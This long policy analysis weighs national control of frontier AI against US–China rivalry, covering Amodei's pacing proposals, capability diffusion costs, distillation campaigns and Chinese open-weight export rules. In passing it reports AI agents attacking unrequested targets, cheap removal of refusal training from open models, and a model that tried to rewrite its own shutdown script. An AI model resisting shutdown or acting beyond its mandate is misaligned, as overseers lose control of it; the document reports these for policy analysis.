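In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, and Anthropic joined them, according to Axios. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He did so mainly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within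 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

On 30 November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and the embedded evaluators. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the legislation would also let the government block training or releases, and would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

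The most prominent American proposal for slowing AI, Amodei's, depends on staying ahead of China. He rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His September essay promised time for safety work without giving up the American lead, and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, saw the essay as a move in the race and dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*).

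Some American critics thought Anthropic's slowdown plan gave too much away to China, as Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Before his September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails (*'Under human control'*, 2026). At the end of September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen found that Washington had still passed no new law by December.

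Other explanations fit this outcome about as well as fear of China does. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November outline "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its fixed costs and startups could not. That objection would apply even without competition from China. Republicans in Congress had followed Trump's lead in opposing AI rules, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to change when Democrats take over both chambers in January. If a change of majority is enough to pass a law, competition with China was not the main obstacle.

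The other large developers were fairly supportive. On the day of the November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, but that seems to describe Washington better than the companies.

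Much of the race is also between American companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attributes it to a contest for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning that contest. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic has by itself adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. One would expect this from a company that would lose ground by waiting alone. The American government could remove that problem among its own developers with an ordinary statute, without Beijing's cooperation. This part of the evidence therefore supports the view that national control could be enough.

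The people closest to the models may also estimate r to be higher than the officials do. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If the employees are right, the governments may be choosing lax control because they have underestimated the danger. Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide better feedback from inside the companies, and that might then change American policy more than any promise from China.

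### Where rivalry has tightened control

Competition has also made Washington much stricter in some areas. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and it later extended the restrictions to more chips and more Chinese companies. In April 2025 it banned sales of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline relied on the same body of law.

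These rules are costly, and a government that only wanted to free its companies from regulation would not have imposed them. But they control who may have the technology and do little to make American models safe when Americans use them, so a state can tighten them while becoming less strict about safety.

Competition with the Soviet Union weakened control inside the United States early in the nuclear race. The United States kept its plutonium production extremely secret. In December 1949, operators at the Hanford plant in Washington state released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants from a distance. People living downwind did not find out until 1986.

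China's example suggests that competition does not always loosen rules. China is behind in computing power and so has a strong motive to cut corners, yet its review of public releases is compulsory, unlike the American one. However, that review mainly checks for political content. The Communist Party would itself suffer if it lost control over information, so it has reason to keep these rules however fast the Americans move. The incentive is weaker for a rule against a disaster that would harm both countries, because much of the benefit would go to the rival.

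Xi has sounded more open to limits than Trump. But a country that is behind loses little by praising restraint, since most proposed limits would slow the leader more. Xi's calls for human control will be better evidence of willingness to accept limits once a Chinese developer has had to give something up because of them.

### Doubts about the race itself

Some scholars think the arms-race description is wrong or exaggerated. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He still worried that belief in a race could lead armed forces to skimp on testing.

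In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei says. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter as well.

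Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A lead that disappears so quickly is worth less. If L were 3 instead of 10 in the two-state model, strict control would be best for both states even with r at 0.5%. Two governments that wrongly believed L was 10 would then each lose 10 needlessly.

The counterargument is that leads may grow once AI does most of the work of improving AI. A company a few months ahead could then extend its lead, and L would be much larger than it looked in 2025. The sceptics have the stronger case about past leads, but this possibility makes it risky to assume that future leads will also be short-lived.

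The Cairo Review calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy and notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Showing that the race rests on a mistake would not by itself stop it, because each government acts on its own beliefs and its guess about the other's. But showing this would give the two governments something useful that they could discuss without inspectors.

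### A costly rule that only one state keeps

The best evidence about political will would come from a state that kept an expensive safety rule even though its rival clearly had none. The Cold War offers one case of failure and one of success.

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States did so on 15 September.

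By contrast, President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban but secretly built a much larger programme. In 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, the United States publicly said it suspected Soviet cheating, but it did not resume making the weapons.

The two-state model accounts for both cases. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so L was small, and they feared that American research would help other countries build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nuclear tests, however, seemed valuable to leaders on both sides. Many officials now talk about AI as their predecessors talked about nuclear weapons, which suggests that one-sided restraint is less likely.

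Amodei's waiting period could provide a similar test for AI. Suppose Congress made it law in 2027, and a Chinese developer with no such rule then released a model as good as the best American ones. If Congress kept the wait, the case for WILL would be much stronger. If lawmakers dropped the wait but kept rules that don't affect the race, such as those on deepfakes, competition would be the likely reason. They might also make the wait apply only while China had a matching rule. Washington would then be willing to accept the limit under an agreement, but not to keep it alone.

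## How long frontier capabilities stay within the two states

Even if both governments were willing to hold back dangerous AI, they could only restrain the developers they can reach. REACH, the premise that dangerous development happens where one of the two can stop it, looks fairly safe in 2026. It may not stay true once a capability becomes cheap enough for developers elsewhere to reproduce.

A capability can spread because chips get cheaper or because developers find methods that need less computing. It can also spread when researchers change employers, when companies train their models on a better model's answers, or when someone steals a model.

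### The falling price of a given capability

Suppose a model with some dangerous capability first cost C dollars to train, and the cost of training an equally capable one falls by a factor g each year. After t years the cost is C/g^t. A developer with a budget of B dollars can afford it when that figure has fallen to B, which takes

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years.

If C is $1 billion and B is $50 million, the wait is about 2.7 years when g is 3 and 1.3 years when g is 10.

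Two trends make up g. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes computing power per dollar as improving by about 1.3× a year. It also uses an older estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Multiplying the two gives a g of about 3.9.

Newer estimates of progress in methods are mostly higher, and very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests into a single capability scale, estimates 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing, which are more relevant to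 followers. It finds a rate of 16× to 60×, depending on how the data are averaged, and forecasts about 20× for the following year, with an interval from 2× to 200×. At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly 3× to 4×, one of them a guess by Amodei.

The table shows how long developers with different budgets would wait for a capability that first cost $1 billion, if chips also improve by 1.3× a year.

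| Yearly fall in computing needed | $500 million budget | $50 million budget | $1 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 9 months | 3.1 years | 7.2 years |
| 3× | 6 months | 2.2 years | 5.1 years |
| 10× | 3 months | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 50× | 2 months | 9 months | 1.7 years |

The waits vary much less than the estimates of the rate, g, because they depend on its logarithm. A 25-fold disagreement about the rate changes the wait by a factor of about four. So even very poor data are enough to estimate that a well-funded company would probably need between several months and three years, and that a small group would need longer.

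The estimates are poor mainly because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used and AI models soon reach the top scores on the tests. Epoch AI adds that statistical models often wrongly assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Developers can also tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at real work, which would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

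Small developers may also gain less from new methods than large ones do, but a company with $50 million to spend on training would still get most of the benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs at different scales and found that the biggest improvements help mostly in large training runs. At 10^16 operations, ten years of better methods might have raised efficiency by only a factor of 20, against an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field as a whole. But 10^16 operations is a tiny run. DeepSeek quoted $5.6 million for training its V3 model, which used about 3 × 10^24 operations, so $50 million might buy nearly ten times as many.

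The formula counts only the cost of one successful training run. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, and including those costs would lengthen the wait. The formula also assumes that followers can use the best methods as soon as someone invents them.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. Under the *access effect*, more developers can afford a given capability. The paper's example is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, with the cost falling by a factor of about 3.8 each year. Under the *performance effect*, the same budget buys a better model than before. The richest developers benefit too, so they can stay ahead while their old capabilities spread.

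The largest developers have also been spending more each year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year. If the run in the example cost $1 billion this year, next year's would use five times the computing on chips that are 1.3 times better value, and would cost about $3.8 billion. With methods improving by 10× a year, the $50 million developer waits 1.2 years for this year's capability, 1.7 years for next year's and 2.2 years for the one after that. It falls further behind the frontier even though it gets every one of these capabilities in the end. (If spending at the top levelled off, the waits would stop growing.)

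American and Chinese companies could keep the best models for many years without being the only ones to hold a given dangerous capability. A model that can break into a badly defended hospital network is just as dangerous to that hospital even if a much better model exists in California. Pilz and colleagues describe *performance ceilings*, where a model is already good enough for a task, so further improvement adds little and followers catch up on that task.

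The concentration figures that support REACH are mostly evidence on the first question. On the second, the premise holds for only a limited time after each capability first appears.

Some capabilities may never have been confined to the United States and China. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 operations to train. That is a millionth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Universities in dozens of countries could train specialised biological models of this kind, which could help someone design a weapon.

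The access effect would also limit what a joint pause by Washington and Beijing could achieve. Developers elsewhere would keep catching up, though probably more slowly, since frontier companies invent many of the methods those developers use.

### Developers outside the two states

Mistral and Cohere, both near California's threshold in July 2026, are well funded. Mistral raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025, with ASML as its main investor, and Cohere raised $500 million that August. If Cohere spent a tenth of that $500 million on one training run, it would match the $50 million developer in the table.

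Governments are paying for some of the other projects. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams for a national programme that aims for at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In Japan, Sakana AI became known for combining existing models, which costs far less than training very large ones. The United Arab Emirates has money and access to American chips, but researchers in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, on a model that Alibaba had published. These projects aim to follow closely or to specialise, and none looks like a bid to overtake the leading American companies.

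Several of these companies grew out of American laboratories. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral. Cohere and Sakana each have a founder who co-wrote the 2017 Google paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Frontier developers have since stopped publishing most of their methods, so Pilz and colleagues expect those methods to spread mainly when employees change companies. A host state could slow that spread by enforcing agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, but this could hurt its own industry. California refuses to enforce most such agreements, and many people credit that rule with part of Silicon Valley's success.

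Matching any earlier model gets cheaper over time, but reaching the frontier may get more expensive. Leicht, who doubts that other countries can constrain American developers, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. He expects that price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

Leicht calls the figure an educated guess and thinks the project probably won't happen. The allies could afford it together, but he knows of no treasury that would borrow its share for a venture without a business case. They would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, whose sale Washington could block. At least at first, the engineers would also want American coding agents, which Washington or the companies could withhold. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think such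 countries have a better chance of competing on how well they adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies.

A cheaper plan is to stay a few months behind the frontier. In the same interview, which 80,000 Hours published, Leicht distinguishes two ways to do this. A country can do all the work independently but more slowly, in which case it pays almost as much as the leader for a worse model. Or it can copy what it sees at the frontier, which costs less but works only while the leaders let outsiders use their best models. If the United States kept those models inside its companies, countries that copy would slow down a lot.

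### Copying from a stronger model

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, is the main way to copy a model's abilities without access to the model itself. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That was a favourable case, because its makers had the whole teacher model on their own computers, while a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic sees only the model's text. But a much smaller saving would still shorten the wait. If distillation cut the $1 billion cost to $250 million, and methods improved by 10× a year, the $50 million developer would wait less than eight months instead of fourteen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its 6× estimate, so any such saving would come on top of it.

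In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies allege that the six have collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) since at least late 2024, often through "transfer stations", resellers that hide the customer's identity and location. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They also say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the Commerce Department took offline in June.

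The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This cannot be right as written, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The error may be careless drafting, and it does not show that the campaigns were invented, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

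Anthropic has published more specific numbers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, totals the company's disclosures at at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes most of them to operators linked to Alibaba, during a campaign of about six weeks in spring 2026. These are a competitor's allegations, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts.

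Chinese developers' use of distillation is less disputed than how much it explains the narrowing gap with American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one openly published project, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments.

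The size of the gap over time doesn't show how much distillation helped Chinese companies. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, SCSP puts the American lead at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The lead therefore grew between January and November 2025, when, according to the agencies, the distillation campaigns were already under way. Distillation on that scale evidently wasn't enough for Chinese companies to keep up, though they might have fallen further behind without it. SCSP itself warns that convergence does not establish causation.

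Both ends of these campaigns are in host states, which matters for REACH because a capability that moves from San Francisco to Hangzhou is still somewhere that one of the two governments can regulate. But a company in a third country could use the same resellers, and the American developers evidently had trouble keeping out even six firms they were watching for. The agencies advise the developers to share intelligence and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that stopping companies from buying up other people's conversations with the models is much harder.

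Theft would make the cost formula irrelevant, because a thief who copies the weights gets the finished capability at once. Stolen designs for physical weapons have been less useful. Abdul Qadeer Khan left the Netherlands in 1975 with plans for uranium centrifuges, and Pakistan still needed about a decade to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Someone who stole a model would need only enough chips to run it. Since the weights sit in the host states' own data centres, though, preventing theft is a matter of STRENGTH, and better national control would directly help. (Weights that a developer publishes spread just as completely, without any theft.)

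### Time for defences, and the limits that chips impose

Defenders of national control can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a delay is enough. If dangerous capabilities appear first in American or Chinese models, the two governments learn about them before anyone else has them and can use that time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that those with stronger models could use them to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could also screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone with a model that can design a pathogen would still have trouble making it.

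Whether the interval is long enough depends on the threat. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may run a scanner on the same old software for ten years. Leicht argues that if a follower stayed four months behind and gave its models away, the United States would be "on a clock" for every defensive operation. A delay also helps little if there is no defence to build. Pilz and colleagues expect some fields, biotechnology in particular, to favour the attacker however good the defender's model is.

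The other part of the reply is that chips are scarce and the two states, especially the United States, have most of them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this matters more than a few months' lead in research because companies can use chips to run more AI workers. AsiaOne notes that distillation does not remove the need for advanced computing power. Countries with less compute than China are in an even weaker position. A follower with few chips could run only a few copies of its model, which would limit a hacking campaign against thousands of targets but would be much less of an obstacle to someone who needed a single good answer about a virus.

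Limiting access to chips does more to keep others from the frontier than from capabilities already behind it. If a model takes 10,000 H100s to train in one year and training methods become 3× more efficient each year, an equally good model needs only about 1,100 two years later. At 10× a year it needs 100, which would fit in one room. In less than three years, the number would fall to 16, the point below which MIRI's draft treaty would stop tracking chips. That last decline would likely be slower, since training on so few chips would probably benefit less from new methods. A government that controls chips to contain a fixed capability has to watch smaller clusters every year, including those in countries where neither Washington nor Beijing can send inspectors.

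### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful measure would be the lag for particular dangerous capabilities. Testing institutes could run the same simulated network attack or biology test on each new model from Mistral, Cohere and the Korean teams, and record how long after the first American or Chinese model each one passed. If the developers also disclosed their training compute confidentially, the institutes could calculate g for followers directly. They would have to include the later stages of training, which Epoch AI says existing estimates don't fully capture because too little data is public. General test scores are a poor substitute, because a model can be two years behind overall but much less far behind at hacking.

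A developer could measure how much distillation contributes by training the same model twice, with and without a stronger model's answers. Researchers could also compare how long capabilities took to appear elsewhere when American companies sold them to the public and when they kept them internal for a while. If the internal ones took much longer, the United States would have more control over the lag than the cost formula suggests.

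tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggling, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. A slowdown would shrink only the second part. The same division would be useful for France or South Korea, where the homegrown part sets how long a pause by the two host states could last.

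Whether these lags are long enough depends on how long defences take. Suppose banks and hospitals need a year to protect themselves against a new kind of attack. With a lag of three years, control by the two states would be enough for that capability if they warned everyone. With a lag of nine months, some country without a frontier developer would have to restrain its own companies for at least three months, and neither the United States nor China could order it to.

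## Whether the two states can control the release of open weights

A developer can spread a capability beyond the two host states within hours by putting a model's weights on the internet. Followers can then use the model without paying to train their own or stealing one. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, distinguishes models with only open weights from fully open-source models, whose makers also share code and training data. The weights matter most for control because they are enough to run and modify the model.

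### One chance to refuse

Before a company publishes a model's weights, a government can order tests, read the results and block the release. After publication, thousands of people in many countries hold copies, and no government can order all of them to delete the model. Governments also learn much less about how the model is used, because it runs on users' own machines and the developer has no record of what they do with it.

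In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model stayed in circulation.

Safeguards also become optional once a model's weights are released. A company that hosts a model can filter questions and answers on its own servers, but those filters do not come with the download. The download does include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training cheaply. Pranav Gade and colleagues did so with a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 in *BadLlama* (2023). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one pattern in each model's internal activity, which a user can erase without retraining.

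Once a model's weights are public, hardware is the main remaining obstacle to running it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 虎嗅's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on one ordinary storage drive. Running the model requires at least 18 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, to hold the weights. Most individuals could not afford to buy that many, but a criminal group could rent them by the hour.

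Testing a model beforehand is more valuable when its weights will be published than when a company will host it, because nobody can undo publication. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model does 20 units of harm for every month it is available. If a company hosts the model and withdraws it after two months, the expected harm is 2 units. If the company publishes it and attackers find it useful for three years, the expected harm is 36 units. If a three-month test always caught the danger and the delay lost 15 units of benefit, the test would be worthwhile before publication but not before hosting.

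If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the Commerce Department's June letter would have achieved almost nothing.

### The more permissive state sets the level

For open weights, the stricter government's rules may make no difference to the rest of the world. Let F be the capability of the best model in a host state and P the highest level that its government lets developers publish. The best open model from that state can then reach the lower of F and P. People everywhere can download the better of the two states' models, so the level available to the world is

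max[min(F_US, P_US), min(F_China, P_China)].

On the index that SCSP used, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. If Washington banned the publication of models above 140 and Beijing had no limit, people anywhere could still download a model that scored 158, even if Washington lowered its limit to 120. If Beijing then set a limit of 145, the highest score among downloadable models would fall to 145, and only a change in Beijing's limit could lower it further.

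One-sided restraint has some use, because the stricter state may have the better models. An American ban would keep Fable's weights off the internet until a Chinese developer published something as good. But with a gap of 5 points, that might not take long, and a government that expects its rival to publish anyway has little safety reason to accept the drawbacks of a ban. It may also have the usual competitive reasons to be lax. This makes open weights one of the clearest cases for at least a bilateral agreement.

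### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. It measured how long open models took to match the leading closed models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks.

The scores of Fable and Kimi K3 suggest that the lag was similar in mid-2026. If the frontier rises by about 15 points a year, a 5-point difference corresponds to four months. This estimate is rough and compares only two models. *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) also reports that recent Chinese releases have significantly narrowed the gap. One of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks.

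The lag in dangerous abilities is less clear. *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, called GLM-5.2 almost as proficient at finding software flaws as Mythos, which Anthropic had announced only three months earlier. But Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) cites a US and British government analysis that rated the offensive hacking abilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind. Both could be right, since finding a flaw is only one step in breaking into a network. Still, the government analysis is better evidence of the danger than RANE's one-line comparison, because it assessed offensive ability.

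Most of the strongest open models seem to be Chinese, though the exact share depends on how many models one counts as leading. Axios describes China as dominating the category, and the models that commentators single out in 2026 come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Downloads are easier to count, but they measure popularity rather than capability. Shayne Longpre and colleagues estimated that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers.

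Chinese policy therefore matters more than American policy for what the rest of the world can download. A lag of three or four months is also much shorter than the time a small developer would usually have to wait before it could afford the training. Banks and hospitals that needed a year to prepare would be exposed for eight or nine months.

### What Beijing wants from open models

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them, and disagrees with observers who took the remark as a decision to keep publishing models whatever the risk. Xi's next point was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against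 loss of control. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed.

He has no doubt that Beijing could stop a release, through the law or by other means. Beijing evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. It also had reasons to like them, because open models bring Chinese technology into work around the world, challenge the high prices of American companies and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They also help companies that are short of chips, because users run the models on their own hardware.

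Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to ban open models out of fear that dissidents would use them against it, because the state already watches closely who says what online. He considers hacking against Chinese interests a more plausible trigger for a ban. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego similarly told Shen that China may come to find such models too dangerous to release as they approach the abilities of Mythos.

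Officials were already considering tighter control when Xi spoke. The commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) to discuss export controls on closed and open models, according to the American think tank FDD (2026). Weaker models would need a simple licence, and stronger ones would face more monitoring. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and stresses that officials had not made any decisions.

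*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, as leaders' view of the country's technological and economic position has changed. If the pattern holds, China may become less willing to release the weights of its best models once its leaders believe it has caught up.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) does two separate things, which early reports sometimes conflated. The headline of *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) made the new controls sound final, while *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*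 (AsiaOne, 2026) called them proposals.

The list was a draft, open for comment until 15 November, but a duty to register came into force at once and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Anyone who transfers a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or passes control of its owner to a foreign party must first register. The form covers the parties, the destination, the technology's purpose and the expected price. Exporters must also register deals they have begun but not finished. Under the announcement, they do not have to wait for approval, so for now the ministry gets information on exports without having to decide on each one.

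南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, gives the most relevant thresholds. The core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model used at least 10^26 operations of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The Ministry of Commerce's answers to journalists, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), show most clearly how the rule would treat different kinds of release.

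| What a developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Has already published it | Outside the rule |
| Publishes it in future | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Offers it abroad through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software use it | Outside the rule |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Installs it locally for others abroad | Within the licensing rule |

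*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 财新, gives the same account of open releases. The ministry says the automatic licence allows an export almost as soon as the company reports it.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to 南风窗. The first two have open versions, which the rule would not cover, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but its top-ten ranking would bring it under the rule if DeepSeek had not already published it. 虎嗅 therefore expects the rule to do more harm to companies that earn money by licensing very large models to foreign cloud providers, as Moonshot does with Amazon, than to companies that give models away.

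This is almost backwards as a safety measure. A foreign cloud company would need a licence to host a model, even though it can filter requests, keep records and withdraw the model later, while an irreversible release to everyone would get a licence automatically. All three conditions could also miss a small specialised model that helped design a virus.

Parts of the draft address misuse more directly. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The ministry warns that "non-state actors" could use such tools against everyone's security. Depending on how strictly officials read the ban, they might apply it to a general model that writes good malware or only to purpose-built hacking tools. If the ban did cover a general model, an automatic licence presumably could not override it.

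Registration did little to slow the first companies. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. The October draft also left out one of the harsher ideas from the summer. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* had reported that officials might stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, but the draft offers an automatic licence to companies that have their chips made abroad.

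### DeepSeek's separate approval for open weights

DeepSeek went further than the ministry on 3 December 2026, when it published its own policy on systemic risk. It remains committed to open weights, but approval to host a model will no longer count as approval to publish it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will judge each model on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

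| Tier | Capability in an area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of critical risks, mitigation, tests without external safeguards, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below critical thresholds, and committee approval |

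Before any open release, DeepSeek will remove its server-side filters and test the model as a downloader would get it. Removing a provider's safeguards can change a model's behaviour considerably. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model shortly before the policy appeared and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

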